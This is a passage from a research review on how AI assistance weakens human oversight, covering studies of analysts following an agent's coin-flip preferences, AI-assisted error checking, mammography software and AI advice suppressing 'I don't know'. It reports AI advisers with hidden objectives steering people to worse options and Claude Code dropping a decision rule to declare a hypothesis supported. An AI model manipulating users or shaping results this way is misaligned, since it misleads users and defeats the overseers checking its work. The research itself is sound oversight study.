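This matters for oversight because people often ask for reasons to check that someone has thought about a decision. A manager who receives a clear, competent defence of per-farm weighting will probably conclude that the analyst considered the alternatives. In this study, the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, so an analyst could write that defence after hearing only one side. Turner similarly concludes that people's disclosures of how much they relied on AI give an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

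It would be better to ask what the analyst would have needed to see to choose the other option, or how much the estimate would change if they had chosen it. Someone who is only repeating someone else's argument may struggle to answer the first question. The second has a numerical answer that the agent can compute in a minute.

### Does it matter who decides?

The agent was instructed to advocate for the option assigned to it. Without that instruction, it might have laid out both options, or stated a preference and moved on, so analysts may follow an ordinary agent less than 86% of the time. Because the option was assigned by coin flip, the agent will often have argued against the one it would normally choose. People followed it anyway, so its influence can't be explained by analysts recognising that it had picked the better option.

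An agent that advocates is also fairly realistic, because analysts often ask an agent what they should do, and the natural reply is a recommendation with reasons. According to KIberblick, the researchers attributed the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The site compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first figure or proposal people encounter pulls their later judgements towards it, whether it comes from a colleague or a machine.

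A more fundamental objection is that deferring did no harm. Following an AI can do visible harm when answers can be scored. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a study in which the rate at which people caught mistakes fell from 36.7% alone to 20.6% with AI help. The farm decisions, however, had no errors to catch. An analyst with an hour to spend and no knowledge of farming could reasonably let a capable assistant choose between two sound methods and use the time to work on the code. Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting wrong advice, and nobody in this part of the study did that.

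This is a good defence of the individual analyst, at least on purely technical choices, but it works less well for a choice such as weighting, which depends on what the cooperative is for. The board has a better claim to settle that than the analyst or the agent, but it can only do so if someone tells it there was a choice. An analyst who had wrestled with the question might have put it in the report, while one who accepted the agent's proposal in passing may not have noticed the choice at all.

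The defence also assumes that the agent's preferences are harmless, which the participants had no way of checking. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated four options, one of them better by design, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The options were for purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or for personal difficulties, such as a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer one by roughly five to eight times. In the purchasing scenarios, 87% of the people who consulted one version of these advisers still called it helpful, as did 79% of those who consulted a version trained in influence tactics.

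Those participants were making everyday decisions rather than professional ones, and they could have noticed that the advice was bad. The analysts had even less chance of noticing a problem, because each option came with an honest argument. If an agent consistently favoured the option that suited its developer, but only on questions with two defensible answers, no check for errors would catch it.

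It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. The data were synthetic, the cooperative was fictional, and no farm would lose its adviser because of the result. Analysts with a reputation at stake might argue with the agent more. The session also showed only how much an agent can influence people within an hour, which is too short to show adaptation. People who work with an agent for a year might learn to ask it for the other side of the argument, or they might stop forming their own view before they consult it.

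### Formal authority and real authority

The management scholar Nicolai Foss discussed the study in an essay of 7 November 2026, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?* According to *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026), Foss borrowed a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it.

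In ordinary organisations, formal and real authority often belong to different people. Suppose a manager signs off 100 investment proposals a year and has time to look into 20 of them independently. On the other 80, the manager relies entirely on what the analysts chose to present. The manager has formal authority over all 100 proposals, but the analysts have most of the real authority over those 80, even though nobody has broken a rule or lied.

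Foss argues that an AI agent can occupy the analysts' position. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since an agent is not a subordinate with its own career and incentives. But the farm study makes the division of authority unusually easy to measure. The participants had formal authority over every choice, yet the outcome of about 72% of the analytical decisions depended on the agent's randomly assigned preferences.

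Records of who made a decision may capture only formal authority. Anthropic's classifier, for example, credited people with about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions. If an agent argues for weighting by production and the person replies "yes, weight by production", a classifier could reasonably credit the person, who made the final decision. The coin-flip method tests whether the person would have decided differently if the agent had preferred a different option. Nobody has run that test on ordinary Claude Code sessions, so people's real authority may be close to the 70% figure or far below it.

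Foss thinks real oversight requires expertise, effective authority and independence. He takes independence to mean considering alternatives instead of starting from the AI's framing. Participants in the farm study had expertise, at least in statistics, and could overrule the agent by typing a sentence. Foss thinks the study bears mainly on independence.

Heil also describes a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant where participants checked that the sources behind an answer existed, but not whether they had been updated in 2026. None of them had been. The participants were diligent, but only within limits that the AI had set, like the treasurer who reviewed a matching script using the AI's own definition of a match.

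Foss accepts that an AI may point people towards better assumptions, that it may be the better judge in some cases, and that the rates in this study don't show how often experts defer in general. He shares Bainbridge's worry about expertise, since junior analysts who routinely accept an agent's choice of method may never learn to compare methods. He thinks this depends on how employers organise the work, because an agent that presents competing approaches with their assumptions may support judgement where a single persuasive recommendation discourages it. Herdagdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's view first.

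### When many analysts use the same model

One analyst's unexamined choice may do little damage, because the next analyst might choose differently and their disagreement would show that the answer depends on the method. This protection weakens if both analysts use the same agent.

The researchers also ran the agent 123 times without assigned preferences, and it made the same five choices in 91% of those runs. Five decisions with two options each have 32 possible combinations, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular one about 3% of the time. The ordinary agent clearly has stable preferences of its own.

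Suppose two analysts work separately with this agent, and each follows its preference on 86% of the decisions. They will agree on a given decision whenever both follow it or both depart from it:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

They will agree on all four analytical decisions about a third of the time (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33). If they had chosen independently and each option were equally popular, they would agree on all four about 6% of the time. These figures may overstate the difference, since people may follow an ordinary agent less often than one told to advocate, and analysts without AI also share habits. But a reader who saw two matching reports could not tell whether the analysts had followed an agent or reached the same decisions independently.

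Agreement is much weaker evidence when it has a common source. Whether the advisory service raises productivity by 4% has a true answer, even if there is no single right method for finding it. Suppose five teams independently choose between two policies that are equally likely to be right, and each team has a 70% chance of recommending the right one. If all five make the same recommendation, the odds that they are right are 0.7⁵ to 0.3⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all five instead followed one agent that is right 70% of the time, their shared recommendation has only a 70% chance of being right, so the other four reports add no evidence to the first.

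Foss gives the example of three departments that recommend the same investment after using the same AI. If the organisation counts these as three assessments, it mistakes three approvals for the separate evaluations it needed.

Some evidence suggests that agents do not narrow the range of methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question using the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code tried even more, averaging 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates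 were mostly close to the human ones.

The difference from the farm study may come from the task. The immigration question was open-ended and the agents could report dozens of models, whereas the farm analysts had to choose one option at each decision. An agent may try both ways of weighting when it can report both, yet prefer the same one every time it must choose. Variety within a run also does not guarantee variety between runs. If every run tried the same 53 models, each would include many approaches, but the twentieth run would add nothing to the first. The runs were not that uniform, but some choices recurred. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used the main alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Both agents also departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale, apparently because they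 drew on a more uniform set of questions.

Alizadeh and colleagues found a larger problem in how the agents interpreted their results. Giving an agent the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration changed its methods but not its overall estimates or conclusions. But when Claude Code was told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. It did so mainly by leaving out the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates, such as requiring four of six to be negative and statistically significant. The estimates themselves hardly changed, so someone who checked only the numbers would have seen nothing unusual.

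Analysts who share a model may therefore agree because they adopted its preferred methods, as in the farm study, or because they gave it similar instructions that steered it toward similar conclusions. A second team can test for either cause by changing the model, setting the rule for drawing a conclusion before anyone sees the estimates, or having one person make the main choices without an agent.

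The problem is most awkward when the analysis is about AI. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that AI preferences could determine decisions in research meant to keep AI safe. This research involves many choices like those at Greenfields, including which behaviours to count as failures and whether to weight a rare, severe failure more heavily than a common, trivial one. If several teams use the same model to help them evaluate that model, its preferences may shape the standard in every report and lead the reports to agree.

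## Checking AI outputs with an AI assistant's help

People who have to check long or technical AI output can ask an AI to help. A good assistant would make errors easier to spot, but the assistants that Shi, Christ and colleagues tested in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) seem to have made people less likely to correct errors. With one kind of help, people's overall accuracy rose even though they corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

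### The items and the two kinds of help

The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Each item had a reference answer.

| What people had to judge | Items |
|---|---|
| Which statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Which of two AI replies a user preferred | 800 |
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it | 640 |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 464 |
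| Reasoning puzzles, such as working out who is lying | 300 |
| Factual questions that usually require a web search | 300 |
| Questions about bias and fairness, based on legislation and medical sources | 120 |
| Whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously | 106 |

Three people answered each item without help, three others with one kind of help, and three more with another kind. Each group's most common answer counted as the group's answer. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered the items on their own.

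For the first kind of help, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument, and the person chose one. The candidates appeared in random order, and people couldn't see which was Sonnet's top answer or how confident it was. The researchers wanted to know whether seeing alternatives would help people notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong.

Gemini provided the second kind, which splits the task into smaller questions:

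1. Gemini states what the person has to decide and breaks it into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask several times. The more often its answers agree, the higher its confidence.
3. The person sees the high-confidence answers already filled in, can edit them, and answers the remaining subtasks.
4. Gemini either breaks down whatever is still unresolved or combines the answers into a final response for the person to review.

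### Corrections lost behind a steady average

As before, *e* is the model's error rate and *c* is the catch rate, which here means people's accuracy on the items the model got wrong. Let *r* be their accuracy on the items it got right. Their overall accuracy is then

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

The first term, *e* × *c*, is the share of all items on which a person could correct the model. Help can lower *c* and raise *r* at the same time, so that overall accuracy barely changes.

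| People's results, without help → with help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong (*c*) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy when the model was right (*r*) | about 76% → 84% | about 78% → 89% |
| Share of all items on which people could correct the model | 12.7% → about 7.1% | 13.2% → about 8.0% |

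Sonnet on its own got 34.7% of the items wrong, or 347 in every 1,000. People without help got 127 of those 347 right, while people who saw Sonnet's candidates got 71 right, 56 fewer. On the 653 items Sonnet got right, people without help got about 498 right and those who saw its candidates got about 546 right, 48 more. This gain almost cancels the loss, so average accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

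The average is the right measure if the person's answer is final. But if the person is there to catch the model's mistakes, the 48 extra correct answers are worth less, because the model already had those items right. Their main benefit is fewer false alarms. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people would get 78.0% of items right using the answers people gave without help, but only about 72.4% using the answers they gave with help.

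With Gemini's subtasks, average accuracy rose by two points, but the share of items on which people could correct Gemini fell by more than a third.

### Unsafe plans and missing searches

Some of the robot items were detailed plans that the robot should have refused. People without help judged these correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for people who worked through subtasks. At those rates, people would let through about 10 of every 100 unsafe plans without help, 19 with candidate answers and 15 with subtasks.

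People with help did better on the safe plans, so they may have become more willing to approve plans in general rather than worse at telling safe from unsafe. This still weakens oversight, because a robot that carries out an unsafe task may start a fire, which is worse than wasting someone's time by refusing a safe one. Also, only 11 people judged the robot items without help, making roughly 175 judgements each, so a few unusually cautious people could account for part of the difference.

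Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the bias and fairness questions by more than 30 points, but Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points. Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping people, and this probably caused much of the drop. Without the factual questions, Sonnet's help would have raised average accuracy by about 1.3 points. But the factual questions can't explain most of the lost corrections, because they were only a small part of the items Sonnet got wrong.

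### A correct answer on the screen

People often chose a wrong answer when they had also been shown the right one. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on the paired replies. These items had only two possible answers, so choosing at random would have been right about half the time. People couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, which suggests that its arguments for the wrong answer were more persuasive.

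In one deception item, an AI trading agent had bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. The reference answer was that this message was not deceptive, because the agent had disclosed that the tips played a role. All three people who worked without help agreed. Sonnet wrote arguments for both answers, and all three people who saw them called the message deceptive, though with less confidence than the people who had worked alone.

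The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. People mostly reviewed Gemini's answers instead of working out their own.

The choice of subtasks can also steer the result. In one item, people chose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. One of Gemini's subtasks was to decide which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and Gemini filled in "Option B" as the answer. All three people who worked through the subtasks chose B, while all three without help chose A, the reply the user preferred. The people with help took between one and six minutes, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the others, but they spent that time on Gemini's questions. Preferring B is not necessarily a mistake, especially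 as nobody saw the earlier conversation. But a supervisor who watched the people with help work carefully through each step could easily have mistaken their agreement with Gemini's answer for an independent judgement.

### When people and models fail together

Even without help, people tended to fail on the same items as the models. They got 62.5% of all items right, but only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the two figures would have been the same. Some items are probably hard for everyone, and a few reference answers are questionable.

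Shi and colleagues measure this overlap by comparing how often both were wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent:

excess overlap = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(model wrong)

Without help, shared errors exceeded the number expected by chance by about 9 items in 100 (0.220 − 0.375 × 0.347 ≈ 0.09). With Sonnet's candidates, the excess rose to about 14 items in 100 (0.276 − 0.383 × 0.347 ≈ 0.14).

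Sonnet's mistakes overlapped even more with those of a second AI model, Gemini, than with people's. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means being right and wrong on exactly the same items, Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people working alone scored 0.41 with the models. People working alone were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight datasets. In one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

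In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, by contrast, people caught very few of the dangerous commands that an AI classifier missed. One likely reason is that those testers came across the commands while trying to get other work done, whereas participants here only had to judge each item.

People and models make different errors, but to benefit from this, an organisation needs to know when to believe the person over the model. The researchers tested rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by comparing confidence, in 260 configurations. Even with the best rule for each configuration, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. One problem was that the model could be consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, people had the right answer but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts,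 so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer.

### Did the help cause the change?

The experiment was not a randomised comparison. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and ran a separate study for each condition. They have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so the people who received help may have differed from those who did not.

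But a less capable or less careful group would probably have done worse on all kinds of items. The groups with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as would happen if they were following its suggestions. The same pattern appears among individuals when all eight datasets count equally. With Sonnet's candidates, people were 12.6 points less accurate on the items Sonnet got wrong and 10.7 points more accurate on those it got right. With Gemini's subtasks, the corresponding differences were 10.8 and 17.5 points. None of these four differences is likely to be due to chance.

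The study cannot show which kind of help was better, because Sonnet provided one and Gemini the other. The participants were crowd workers paid $15 for a session of about an hour, and specialists might have resisted wrong suggestions more often. An hour is also too short to show a lasting loss of independence, although the participants' errors moved in that direction.

Processing mistakes could also have distorted the results. At one stage, the software that read people's answers discarded 25.8% of the culture responses given without help but almost none of those given with subtasks. This accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent advantage. The researchers corrected this error, but they have not released the human ratings, so outsiders can't check for similar ones.

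### Evidence without a verdict

Other experiments suggest that the harm from an assistant's help depends on what the assistant shows people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People did not get worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, perhaps because they had answered so few of those questions correctly without help.

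A team at Google DeepMind had more success with fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences written by AI. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

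The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. People shown only the evidence still have to decide whether it supports the sentence, a step they can skip when they are given a verdict.

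As people became better at fact-checking with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer began to make them less accurate. An employer who tested an assistant only on newcomers could therefore keep using it after it had started causing experienced staff to make more mistakes.

### Teams checking published research

In a randomised test, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science paper, find errors in its code or data, and propose further checks. The errors were made by people, not by an AI. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they wished, and some had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the paper or the code themselves.

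| Average per team | No AI | ChatGPT as assistant | ChatGPT in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes to reproduce the results, among teams that did | 82 | 93 | 180 |

A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in a main variable. After adjusting for differences such as the event and the team's experience, the researchers estimated that teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found about one fewer major error than teams without AI (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7 fewer). The differences between these two groups in minor errors and reproduction rates could be due to chance.

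In focus groups, participants who had used ChatGPT as an assistant said it sped up their work, but the recorded times don't clearly show that it did.

The experiment does not show why the assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT when it failed to mention a problem, or spent time writing prompts instead of reading code. Among the assisted teams, those that sent more prompts tended to find more errors, though the groups were too small to be sure. This is some evidence against the view that people notice less as they use an assistant more.

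The size of the effect is also uncertain. Teams in every group missed most of the errors the organisers already knew about. The share missed was only about four percentage points higher with the assistant than without AI, and that difference could be due to chance. The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models are far better at finding errors in code. A better assistant would probably help teams find more errors, but teams that relied on it could still miss the ones it overlooked.

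### Mammograms with computer marks

Radiologists faced a similar problem two decades ago. Computer-aided detection software marked areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, so that readers would not overlook them. In a British trial, 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms both with and without the software, and on average it made no significant difference to how many cancers they found.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, then tested readers on 60 mammograms in which the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers from the trial saw the software's marks, and 19 other readers worked without them. On the nine cancers the software had left completely unmarked, readers with the software made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

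The software marked many healthy areas, so a mammogram with no marks may have seemed especially safe. Readers had also learned during the trial that the software found most cancers. Of the ten who later returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, when it had missed about twice as many. But the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software also did somewhat worse on the cancers that the software marked correctly. Some of the gap may therefore be due to differences between the readers in the two groups.

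Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial and found that the software helped some readers and hindered others, which the average result did not show. They scored each reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader caught minus the share of healthy cases the reader wrongly recalled. With the software, the 44 lower-scoring readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six highest-scoring readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%.

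The software was least useful on the difficult cancers, where the best readers had most to contribute. It correctly marked only 27% of these, compared with 82% of the easier ones. People and the software tended to do poorly on the same cases, as people and AI models did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

The result for the best readers is fragile. It comes from 89 readings by six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided session they compared with the aided one, so some of the six may have been lucky in that session and would have looked worse in the other anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explains much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught. But that correlation narrowly missed significance.

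*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites the six readers as evidence that skilled people are not immune to a machine's influence. This is plausible, but expertise may still give some protection. In Dratsch's experiment with false suggestions, very experienced radiologists made far fewer mistakes than inexperienced ones.

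## Wrong AI advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People who check an AI's work can sometimes hold off on accepting or rejecting it. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can ask a colleague, and a programmer can leave a change unapproved until someone who knows the code has read it. But first they have to notice that they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants who could see an AI's answer almost never said "I don't know", even though the answer was nearly always wrong.

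### Six questions about films

The participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. These details seldom appear in writing, so an AI trained mostly on text tends to invent them. Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, gave different wrong answers, including a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a vintage Fiat 600. Participants could always write that they didn't know or leave the answer blank, and the researchers counted either as declining to answer.

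The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong because, when an AI is usually right, a person who stops saying "I don't know" may just be making good use of its advice.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also paid half of the participants for accuracy. These participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

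| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (AI answers on request) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth (AI answers on request) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth (AI answers always displayed) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

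People declined about as rarely when they had to ask for the AI's answer as when it appeared automatically.

The AI's answers replaced people's correct answers as well as their admissions of ignorance. In the fifth experiment, unpaid participants without AI declined 35 of every 100 questions, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. Those who saw the AI's answers declined one, got seven right and got 92 wrong. The drop of 20 correct answers is a loss of independence, because people gave up answers they knew or could have guessed and made the AI's mistakes instead. They seem to have copied most of what they saw. Copying everything would have scored at least 6%, because one of the 18 recorded AI answers, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, counted as acceptable.

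Only the third experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, unpaid participants averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it, although those with AI got only 10% of the questions right. Paid participants averaged 38 without AI and 74 with it.

### What people did when accuracy paid

Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining, so anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should have declined. In the fourth and fifth experiments, those without AI were right on about 45% of the questions they answered and lost an average of 3 or 4 cents over the six questions. Those with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents.

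In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payment rule at every question, pay raised the share of questions they declined to answer by nine percentage points without AI and six with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on declining, but they found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments.

Paid participants also asked for the AI's answer less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In the fifth experiment everyone saw the AI's answer, yet pay still doubled accuracy, from 7% to 14%, so some paid participants must have rejected answers they would otherwise have copied. People seem able to doubt an AI when they have a reason to, though 10 cents was not enough to make most of them do so. The experiments did not test larger sums or a risk to someone's reputation.

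### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning about the task.

The participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

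Participants with AI had a chat window beside each problem, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the AI give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a laboratory. Those with AI opened the chat on just over half of the problems.

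| First experiment | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, if they opened the chat | 92.7% | 79.8% | – |
| Solved the problem, whether or not they opened it | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% overstates how many people the AI misled, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results from 455 people who attempted similar problems without AI. They gave the tempting answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38%. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer solved about 20% of those problems. If they would otherwise have solved about 46%, like the group without AI in those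 experiments, the wrong answers lowered the share they solved by about 26 percentage points.

For a similar reason, following a wrong answer does not prove that someone stopped thinking. A person who works through the bat-and-ball problem, reaches the wrong answer of 10 cents and then sees that the AI gave the same answer would count as showing cognitive surrender. The experiments are better evidence that people make the same errors as the AI than of how they reach those errors.

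People who trusted AI more were more likely to answer incorrectly when the AI was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, were less affected. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how often people who had opened the chat followed its wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without).

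In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. But they also did much better without AI. On the one problem each person solved alone, accuracy was 64% with pay and feedback and 42% without. On problems where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 46% with pay and feedback and 31% without. Accuracy was therefore about 19 percentage points lower with wrong advice than without AI in the group that received pay and feedback, and 12 points lower in the other group. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but there is little sign here that they reduced the harm from a wrong answer.

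### Finding out that the AI was wrong

The third experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because the same people received both. Marcoccia and colleagues varied pay alone, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In the third of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them. For some students the AI was right on the first four questions, and for others it was wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer of which the student had been very sure (95% on average). Among students who could discuss the questions with the AI, the share who gave up their correct answer was:

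| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference (38% versus 48%) could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong AI as less accurate but followed its advice on the last question just as often.

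When people got feedback on whether the AI had been right, they were less easily misled by an AI that had been wrong before, but more easily misled by one that had been right. Students who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer two times in three. Many overseers face the same risk, because they either seldom learn whether the AI was right or have seen it succeed so often that they take its next mistake for another success.

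### Why the doubt never comes

In a simple model, whether someone answers a question depends on how sure they feel and how sure they think they need to be. Suppose someone feels 30% sure what car Monica drives and wants to be at least 50% sure before answering. They will decline or look it up. If an AI then fluently tells them that it is a 2007 Fiat 500, they may feel 75% sure and write that down. Or they may still feel only 30% sure but decide that this is enough now that they have a plausible answer.

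Marcoccia and colleagues favour the second explanation, that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people think they know enough, but their confidence ratings are more direct evidence for the first. Under either explanation, people check less, because they usually check when they feel unsure, and the AI's answer removes that feeling or makes it seem unimportant. Under the inspection rule, programmers compare the benefit of a check with the time and effort it takes, but someone who feels they already know the answer never makes that comparison.

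Jones and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that people are swayed by an AI's explanation as well as its answer. Of the students who saw only one line stating which answer was correct, 17% gave up their own answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question with the AI. Someone given only an answer can still ask why the AI thinks so, but a good explanation may satisfy them before they ask.

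The film participants may also have copied the AI for more mundane reasons. Their basic fee was 30 pence, and copying was the quickest way to finish. They may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't give them a useless AI. Marcoccia and colleagues say they can't tell whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer they had been given, or never felt the doubt that would have made them pause.

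### When following the AI is sensible

Nobody told the film participants that the AI was nearly always wrong. If they were used to AI that is usually right, they had good reason to prefer this one's answer to their own guess. Shaw told the psychology news site PsyPost that using AI is not irrational and can improve judgement in many settings (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

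His own data support this. In the first experiment with Nave, people with AI solved about 51% of the problems on average and people without it 46%, even though the AI was wrong half the time. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved about 67% (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical model that freely accepting advice from an AI more accurate than oneself can work well, even for people who are poor at spotting its errors.

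But overseers are there to catch the errors that remain. On the problems the AI got wrong, the miss rate *m* was 54% for people without AI and 69% for people with it. A more accurate AI would not by itself reduce the 69% rate.

Advice that is usually right might make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right, but they found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the other film questions correctly and all failed on the one about Monica's car. Someone who had verified the other answers would have had good reason to believe the wrong one, like the students who had seen the AI succeed four times.

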